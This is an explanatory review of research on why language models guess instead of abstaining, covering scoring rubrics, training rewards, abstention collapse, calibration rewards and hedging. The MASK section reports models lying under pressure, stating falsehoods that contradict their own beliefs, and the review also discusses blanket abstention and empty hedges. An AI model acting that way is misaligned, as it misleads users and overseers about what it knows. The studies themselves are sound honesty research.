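Benchmarks usually don't state whether wrong answers lose marks, so a model has to infer it. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", test questions that state how wrong answers and abstentions count. For a threshold of 75%, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and that an abstention would count as 75% correct. For a threshold of zero, they told it never to abstain.

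*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations* tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice without any mention of scoring, and twice more at each of four thresholds (0%, 50%, 75% and 90%), which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The notes accompanying the paper's code list GPT-5.2 where the paper names GPT-5, so it is unclear which model was tested.

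The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors. They showed each model its two answers and asked whether the answers matched. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The table shows points per 100 questions without and with this consistency check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told never to abstain | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
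|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models when the questions did not mention scoring. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. But accuracy and net score together imply that, per hundred questions, the check removed about 19 of Gemini's 28 wrong answers and 10 of its 71 right ones. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones.

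With the rule stated, the check helped every model at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining can never raise accuracy, but when the instruction ruled it out, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which explains the gain at zero. An open rubric makes this adjustment possible, since a system given the rule can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do. But the check also raised the net score of all four models when the rule was not stated. So penalizing errors was enough to make the check worthwhile, and telling the models about the penalty mainly helped keep their accuracy high as well.

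The models' results without the check support the scoring explanation most directly. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, with no change to the models. Some of their guessing was evidently a response to what the question seemed to require.

However, GPT-5 scored even higher, 28, with the check alone and no mention of scoring. Comparing two of its answers caught errors that it had not withheld when told the penalty for wrong answers. Treated as a two-level confidence signal, the check had an AUROC of about 0.77 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues collected from earlier studies.

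At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the instruction told the models to abstain when they were less than 75% confident. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still did not abstain enough or did not choose the right questions to abstain on.

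Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. An open rubric measures whether a model can adjust its caution on request, so a model could do this perfectly and still guess too often when the user doesn't state a threshold.

### Small models that respond to the wording and ignore the number

When a model abstains more after a test states its scoring rule, it may be following the confidence threshold or only reacting to the mention of abstaining. To distinguish these explanations, Moon tested 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models came from four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), with three stages of post-training for each family. The test used Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

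At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A model that followed the rule could not abstain less at a higher threshold unless the threshold itself changed its confidence in its answers.

The models already abstained on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, so abstention had little room to rise. Without the line, it had plenty of room but fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one. In the worst case, about 40% of a model's decisions across five thresholds were inconsistent in this way.

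Small changes in wording affected abstention much more than changes in the threshold did. At the same 75% threshold, the model abstained 24% of the time when Moon expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time when the instruction gave no threshold and only permitted it to say "I don't know".

Moon tested whether the models' behavior was due to poor estimates of their own chances of being correct. The prompt showed a model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, and the model had to either give the answer or abstain. On a scale where a perfect rule-follower scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Poor estimates therefore can't fully explain their behavior, because they mostly failed to apply the rule even when given the probability. The result is less clear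 for two of the model families, which partly relied on their own estimate over the stated one.

The high abstention rate lowered the models' scores. At a threshold of 50%, models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% of questions and got 82% of those right. Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, by estimating the chance that each answer was right and releasing only answers above 50%. This system answered 46% of the questions, got 71% of those right, and scored clearly better. However, it needed questions with known answers to convert the models' self-assessments into probabilities, and it didn't always work well on a different kind of question. When the probabilities were fitted on general trivia (TriviaQA) and applied to questions about more obscure subjects (PopQA), the system scored below the simple "I abstain" line at a threshold of 75%.

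Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 points. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, used the threshold when Moon gave them the probability, but hardly adjusted to it when deciding about their own answers. However, OLMo 2 32B scored well above zero at a threshold of 75%, which none of the 12 smaller models did.

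Moon tested no leading commercial models, so the results should not be extended to them. Kalai and colleagues' four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they had at least part of the ability that Moon's small models lacked. Moon's experiment is most useful as a warning about measurement, because only varying the threshold showed that the jump from 20% to 91% was not obedience to the rule. A test that states its rule should therefore use several thresholds and report which questions the model answers at each.

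### What leaderboards and exams reward

AA-Omniscience and, to a lesser degree, Artificial Analysis' overall index are the clearest examples of prominent leaderboards that penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience is only partly an open rubric, because its instructions invite models to abstain but don't state the penalty. Its 50% confidence threshold for answering is also low for medical or legal questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but accuracy is still its main measure.

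The United Nations University (UNU) compares penalties for models with the penalty on older versions of the SAT, the American college admission test. For decades, the SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess had a one-in-five chance of earning a point and a four-in-five chance of losing a quarter, so on average it gained nothing. Under the threshold rule, answering raised a student's expected score if their chance of being right was above 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A student who could rule out even one option should therefore have guessed.

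The College Board dropped the SAT's penalty for wrong answers in 2016, so the test now scores a wrong answer the same as a blank, as most AI benchmarks do. This is easier to defend for an exam than for an AI benchmark, because nobody acts on a student's wrong answers. A penalty also makes a student's score depend partly on willingness to take risks as well as on knowledge. The same problem affects models' scores, which is a reason to publish accuracy and error rates separately even on a test that penalizes mistakes.

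### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Unlike an instruction, which affects one conversation, a training reward can change how a model generally behaves. The usual change gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a negative score for a wrong answer.

In the earlier example, a model made eight attempts at a problem and got two right, five wrong and one "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong scoring, the "I don't know" scored below the group's average, so training discouraged it. If each wrong answer loses a point, the average falls to (2 − 5)/8, or −0.375. The abstention still scores 0, which is now above average, so training reinforces it. With five right answers and two wrong, the average would be +0.375, and training would discourage abstaining. The same reward can therefore teach a model to abstain on problems it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

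*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with a right-or-wrong one, using the same two open models and training method. (This is a different group from the Wei and colleagues who built SimpleQA.) The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
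| Llama 3.1 8B | None of this kind | 32% | 53% | 15% | −21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | −27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Penalty of 1 | 31% | 21% | 49% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None of this kind | 23% | 61% | 16% | −39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 29% | 71% | 1% | −42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Penalty of 1 | 19% | 13% | 69% | 6 |

This is strong evidence for the scoring explanation, at least as it applies to training. Right-or-wrong rewards eliminated almost all abstention, and changing only the reward brought it back. It is also the kind of experiment missing from Naboulsi's study of invented citations. But it doesn't show that public leaderboards lead companies to choose right-or-wrong rewards.

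The results also fit Yona and colleagues' account. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the penalty removed about two-thirds of Llama's wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. Qwen lost about a third of its right answers. If the models in each pair would have given the same answers apart from abstentions, their decisions about when to abstain had AUROCs of roughly 0.76 for Llama and 0.73 for Qwen, well below the 0.95 at which abstaining would lose few right answers. The penalty made the models more cautious, but they still couldn't tell their right answers from their wrong ones very accurately.

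The benefit also depended on the questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, the Llama model trained with the penalty got 8% right and 16% wrong, so it would have scored higher by never answering. When the models were given documents to consult, Llama's average rose to 44% right, with 19% wrong, compared with 52% right and 48% wrong under the right-or-wrong reward.

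*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports a similar comparison from an earlier phase of that project. The researchers trained three open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, under both kinds of reward and tested them on two sets of questions, with confidence thresholds of 60% and 80%. The models trained with the penalty scored better in all six comparisons, but in five they still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

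### Training a model to follow different thresholds

A fixed penalty for wrong answers produces one level of caution, but a useful assistant should guess when it is unsure about a quiz question and not when it is unsure about a drug dose. Researchers have therefore tried to train single models that adjust to whatever confidence threshold is set in the prompt.

The main experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. In one version, the reward used the threshold stated in the prompt. In another, the stated threshold still varied but the reward always used 75%. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the second. There was therefore no sign that matching the reward to the stated threshold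 made the model follow it more closely.

Training made the model much more cautious. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered 79% of the trivia questions and got 43% of those wrong, even with the threshold in the prompt. The four trained versions answered 28% to 46% of the questions and got 22% to 31% of those wrong. Yet none had a higher average score than a simple filter that used the untrained model's judgment of each answer. The differences between training methods varied too much from run to run to be conclusive.

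One difficulty is that the reward subtracts the threshold from the score of every answer. If the model answers in all eight attempts at a question, raising the threshold lowers every score by the same amount, and the change disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The model can learn what the threshold means only from groups of attempts in which it sometimes abstains. The training was also short, with 504 questions per run, so training on more questions might succeed.

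In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li tried to train models to hesitate. According to Moon, a single model that saw the penalty for wrong answers in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better, and at high penalties they beat a threshold applied from outside the model. This suggests that models can learn a fixed level of caution more easily than they can learn to adjust their caution to the penalty.

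Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, without using rewards, on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, even though a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised its answer rate at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, and beat always abstaining at two thresholds it had not seen, but the same added sentence still made it answer almost every question.

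Caution learned this way could disappear when a user asks for a short answer. The finding comes from one small model, but developers could easily run the same test on any model they have trained to abstain.

### When a penalty silences the model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that a model trained with a penalty can stop answering questions altogether, including ones it can easily get right.

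The collapse begins when the training questions are so hard that answering all of them would lose points on average. Training then pushes the model toward abstaining. If the model has not yet learned to treat easy and hard questions very differently, training on the hard ones also makes it less likely to answer the easy ones.

Training of this kind normally includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behavior, and developers usually expect it to prevent such drift. But if *h* is the chance that the model answers, the effects of the reward and the penalty on the model are both proportional to *h*(1 − *h*). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Both effects therefore weaken as the model stops answering, leaving little to bring it back. Similarly, under right-or-wrong rewards, a model that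 has stopped abstaining is hard to train to abstain again.

The collapse is also easy to miss because the training curve keeps rising. A model that starts with a negative average score raises it to zero by abstaining on every question.

Che and colleagues produced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median chance of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1%, and it kept falling. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the model kept answering. All three repetitions gave the same result.

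A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end of the run it was answering many of them again. The researchers trained this larger model only once, so it is unclear how often such recoveries happen.

A common training method can cancel a developer's choice of penalty because it divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one gives a wrong answer. After the division, the wrong answer is about 2.6 units below average, whether it lost 1 point or 9. A right answer would be 2.6 units above. Once a model rarely answers, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold becomes 50%. A developer who wanted the model to answer only at 90% confidence would be training it to answer questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

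TruthRL used this method without collapsing. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was already 1, so the division could not change the threshold, and that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than refusing. In their own experiments, they chose question sets that met the conditions for collapse and required the model to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. They did not test models that can express a refusal in any form.

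### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach still has the model answer, but rewards it for accurately stating how likely it is to be right. The user or developer can then decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call their version RLCR in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that number.

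A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.64. With 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01. The reward therefore penalizes a confident error much more than a wrong answer that the model labels as a guess.

If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when the model reports a confidence *q* equal to *p*, which makes the expected reward *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Other ways of scoring confidence can lack this property. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit for confident errors, can reward wrong answers. Under that rule, a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero has an expected reward of zero, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated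 confidence of 50% has an expected reward of about −0.19. Unless its best answer is at least about 65% likely to be right, the model does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They trained one model with RLCR and another with a right-or-wrong reward, then tested both on the same kind of question and on six other datasets.

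| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind as in training | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Right-or-wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, though, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was still 21 percentage points, too large for a user to take the stated confidence literally.

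The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward still had information about which of its answers were correct. On the familiar kind of question, the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. In this case, the confidence reward mostly taught the model to report information it already had. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found that RLCR made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in three other tests, so the improvement may depend on the model and the measure of confidence.

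For a mathematics variant, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly. They suggest that the imitation stage caused the model to lose some of its knowledge.

Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward as the remedy for collapse. The model has to answer every question during training, so it can't learn to stop answering, and the developer can apply any threshold afterward without retraining. Their reward gives a right answer twice the weight that Damani and colleagues give it. Because *p*² is almost flat near zero, RLCR adds little reward when an answer that is very unlikely to be right becomes slightly better. The extra weight restores the incentive to improve such answers.

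With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after the threshold was applied rose from 47% to about 80%. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy. A separate component read the confidence from the model's activations. Whether the same reward would teach a model to state its doubts in its own words is untested.

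## What less hedging means for honesty and for people who rely on the answers

A reward for accurate confidence penalizes a model for giving a guess without saying it is one. Whether the guess is also dishonest depends on whether the model could have detected that it was guessing.

Three faults can lead a model to give a user the same false birthday. It might say 3 July every time anyone asks, in which case it is simply wrong. It might give the correct autumn date when asked neutrally but switch to 3 July when the user pressures it, which is a lie or close to one. Or it might give three different dates on three occasions, as DeepSeek-V3 did. If it states any of them as fact, it presents a guess as knowledge. Even when the guess is right, stating it as fact misleads the user about how far to trust the next answer.

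### When an unmarked guess is dishonest

A plain statement implies that the speaker has grounds for it. If a model would give a different date when asked again, stating one as fact misreports the model's uncertainty, even if the date is correct. Yona and colleagues take this view and call the accurate expression of uncertainty a form of honesty. They define a model's internal uncertainty as its tendency to contradict itself when it answers again. Researchers can therefore detect such misreporting without knowing the right answer, by asking the same question several times and comparing the replies.

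One argument against calling a confident error dishonest is that a lie, as usually defined, requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. A model with no settled view about a birthday has no belief that its answer could contradict. If nothing inside the model registers doubt, the error is an honest mistake. Many errors may be honest mistakes, since the models in *The Alignment Paradox* usually repeated a confident error when asked again.

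The two views mostly apply to different errors. GPT-4o's probabilities tracked its mistakes far better than its decisions to abstain did, so many of its unhedged answers sounded more certain than its probabilities indicated. "Misleading" still describes those answers better than "dishonest", because nobody has shown that the model was trying to hide its doubt.

### MASK: testing honesty separately from accuracy

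Accuracy tests can't distinguish these faults, because a model that knows more gives fewer false answers whether or not it is honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present such tests as evidence of honesty. Their test compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study that uses the test, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by an earlier false statement. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and they add two more indirect questions if the answer is one of two options.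 If the replies agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

By this definition, a model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. Evasive replies don't count as lies, nor do replies about facts on which the model has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues wrote the prompts so that a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, but they did not check each reply for an intention to deceive.

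Among the ten models for which the researchers list exact rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 27% of the examples, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without pressuring it, whether its statement had been true, its answers matched their labels in 84% of the clear cases. So it could usually recognize its own false statements, whereas models often can't recognize a wrong guess.

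Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models trained with different amounts of computation. Accuracy rose strongly with computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of that fall, because larger models give consistent answers more often and so have more beliefs to contradict. If a small model has consistent beliefs about 50 of 100 facts and a large one about 90, and each contradicts 40% of its beliefs under pressure, the small model tells 20 lies and the large one 36, even though both lie about the same share of their beliefs. The safer conclusion is that scale alone does not make models honest.

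MASK also leaves out most guesses that models don't identify as guesses. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays would fail the consistency check, so none could count as a lie. A model could invent birthdays for people it has never heard of and still get a perfect honesty score on MASK. The published rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how often current models lie under pressure.

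### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). Scoring by accuracy alone treats the last three as equally bad. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, so it doesn't determine how sure a model must be before it answers.

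The 2025 text's rule of thumb is instead to express doubt whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when an error could cause serious harm. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a string of characters that a model can't reliably compute without a tool, so the model should recommend one. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's" breaks the rule, and giving it with no qualification is worse. OpenAI also objects to empty caution, such as calling a mathematics problem too hard without trying it.

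By default, OpenAI preferred phrases such as "I think" and "it might be" to percentages. These phrases make conversation more natural, but a reader can't tell whether "I think" means 55% or 85% confidence.

That ranking comes from the 2025 text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a new version organized around five values. One, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

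In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Both overconfidence and excessive hedging therefore break this rule. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty if the model gives them to placate someone or avoid controversy.

These honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. If a user asks Claude to play a role or write a persuasive essay, false statements in the response don't violate them, although Anthropic's rules against causing harm may still forbid those statements. Some MASK prompts assign the model a role or ask it to draft a text for others, so Anthropic might not count every lie on MASK as a breach of honesty. OpenAI's 2025 text even let a developer tell a chatbot to say, falsely, that it didn't know which model it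 ran on.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe report that honesty and transparency improved, but they give no separate figure for expressing uncertainty. The conversations test 225 separate points, with an average of fewer than three conversations per point. GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score, was also the grader.

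GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions on AA-Omniscience, even though it was invited to admit ignorance. A model can evidently follow most of its developer's rules and still guess often. Anthropic warns more generally on its website that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Keeping the answer and stating the doubt

Both companies' rules allow a model to answer and express doubt at the same time. Yona and colleagues propose pursuing this alongside teaching models more facts. In their view, a model should give its best answer in words that match its internal uncertainty. It would state a date plainly if it would give the same date when asked again, and hedge if it might well give a different one. They compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis that still needs testing.

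Their central example is a group of answers that a model holds with 60% confidence. If the model is well calibrated, 60 of every 100 are right, but it can't tell which. If it declines to answer, it avoids 40 errors but also withholds 60 right answers. If it states all 100 plainly, the user gets 40 false answers that look as reliable as the right ones. Hedging keeps the 60 right answers and warns the user that any of the 100 could be wrong.

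Whether hedging is better than abstaining depends on how much harm a hedged error still does. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point if stated plainly and 0.8 if hedged, a wrong answer loses 3 points if stated plainly and 0.5 if hedged, and no answer scores zero. These values are invented, but their order follows OpenAI's ranking. The table gives the expected score per 100 questions.

| Chance of being right | Abstain | Hedge | State plainly |
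|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −11 | −180 |
| 60% | 0 | 28 | −60 |
| 95% | 0 | 73.5 | 80 |

With these values, a model should abstain when its confidence is below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 93%, and answer plainly above that. If it could only answer plainly or abstain, it should abstain below 75%. Hedging is therefore most valuable for answers with mid-range confidence, including many that a cautious model now withholds.

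Whether hedging is better than abstaining depends on how users respond. At 60% confidence, it is better only if the hedge reduces the loss from a wrong answer from 3 points to less than 1.2. If people ignore the words "I think", a hedged error does as much damage as an unhedged one.

Yona and colleagues think their goal is easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because a model only has to detect how confident it is (60%, for example), not whether its answer is true. They acknowledge that current models do this poorly.

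### Empty hedges and imitated doubt

Yona and colleagues require each hedge to reflect the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. Without this requirement, a model could satisfy the proposal by adding "I may be wrong" to everything, which would be true but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

If "hallucination" means only confident errors, a developer could report fewer hallucinations just by adding hedges, without reducing the number of wrong answers. Most current tests, by contrast, give no credit for warning the user. A fair test would have to count all errors, hedged or not, and measure whether the hedges appear mainly on wrong answers.

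Models may also learn to sound uncertain without tracking what they know. A model might, for example, hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, even when it knows the answer. Yona and colleagues regard this as a fundamental risk. One test they mention is concept injection, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity and check whether its reports about itself change to match. Another is to check whether a model can judge its own knowledge better than a different model can. If the other model predicts its hedges just as well, the hedges may reflect only how hard the questions look.

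Overconfidence is a harder problem, because an overconfident model can report its confidence accurately and still mislead the reader. If post-training has made a model settle on one false date, it will repeat that date every time, and stating it without a hedge will match the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues list preserving the pretrained model's uncertainty through post-training as an open problem. Until someone solves it, their proposal will help mainly with false answers the model is still unsure of.

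A single number or phrase for confidence also omits the reason for the doubt. A user who reads "It depends on what you mean" can clarify the question, while one who reads "I don't remember" has to look elsewhere. To give the right response, a model has to identify the source of its uncertainty as well as the amount.

Developers may worry that users will find hedges tiresome, especially since human raters seem to slightly prefer answers without them. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark a single doubtful date or line of code instead of qualifying the whole response. Their proposal does not cover creative writing, where users want invention.

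### How readers respond to confidence and doubt

Experiments suggest that people trust models too much by default, and that wording can partly correct this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025), participants read models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

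The researchers then changed the explanations to reflect each model's internal confidence. Participants' confidence came closer to the models' accuracy, and participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports the proposal by Yona and colleagues more directly than a survey would, because it shows that readers can use uncertainty when the wording conveys it.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the system used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. The improvement seems to have come from participants accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

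Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Whether a hedge works may therefore depend on small differences in phrasing. A developer can't assume that an expression of doubt in a model's reply is enough to warn users.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, who studied the origins of overconfident language, also found in experiments that people relied heavily on answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. Leaving out "I'm certain" will not protect readers, because they already treat a plain answer as reliable.

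These experiments measure responses to a limited set of questions. Someone who sees "I think" in a chatbot's replies every day may learn what it means or stop noticing it, probably depending on whether the hedged answers are wrong more often than the unhedged ones.

### Why the remaining errors become harder to catch

As models improve, they produce work that fewer people can check, such as legal arguments and proofs. In the 2024 human study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, participants already missed many errors in subjects they did not know well. Yona and colleagues argue that this makes honest communication of uncertainty a safety requirement.

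Greater accuracy also gives people less reason to check. Suppose someone checks half the answers from a model that is wrong 20% of the time. If their checks catch every error in that half, they accept 10 false answers per hundred. Now suppose the model improves until it is wrong only 10% of the time, and the person stops checking. They still accept 10 false answers per hundred, so the improvement has only saved them the work of checking.

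Hedges can make limited checking much more effective if they mark the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the improved model hedges 20 of its 100 answers, and those 20 include 7 of the 10 errors. A user who checks only the hedged answers catches 7 errors and misses 3. Checking 20 answers at random would catch only 2 errors on average. If the model chose what to hedge no better than chance, checking the hedged answers would also catch 2 on average.

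### When a model can look things up

Web search reduces the need to store facts, but a model still has to decide when to search. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a search raises the chance of a right answer to 95% but deducts 0.2 points for time and money. If the model's chance of being right from memory is *p*, answering directly has an expected score of 4*p* − 3. Searching has an expected score of 0.6, so it is better whenever *p* is below 90%. A model that estimates *p* at 99% will skip the search, even if its real chance is 60%.

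Yona and colleagues report that current search agents (systems in which a model decides when to search) often make the opposite mistake and search for information the model already has. Tests that grade only the final answer can't detect either mistake. A model that searches on every question may score well without identifying any gap in its knowledge, and then fail when the search tool returns nothing useful.

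Search also changes what the model should be uncertain about. The six chatbots that repeated the false story about a Chinese cargo plane should have checked whether the news reports rested on independent evidence, and told the user if the reports all relied on one screenshot. One of the hedges suggested in OpenAI's 2025 text, "If my sources are correct", would have suited their replies.

Another example in that text shows how a search can hide a disagreement between sources. Asked for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web and report an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. OpenAI marks the answer 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as a violation because the model's knowledge is probably out of date. The figures differ by about 860,000, far more than the population could plausibly have grown in under three years. The sources must be counting or estimating differently,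 so a model that gives either number alone, even with a citation, hides a doubt the user would want to know about.
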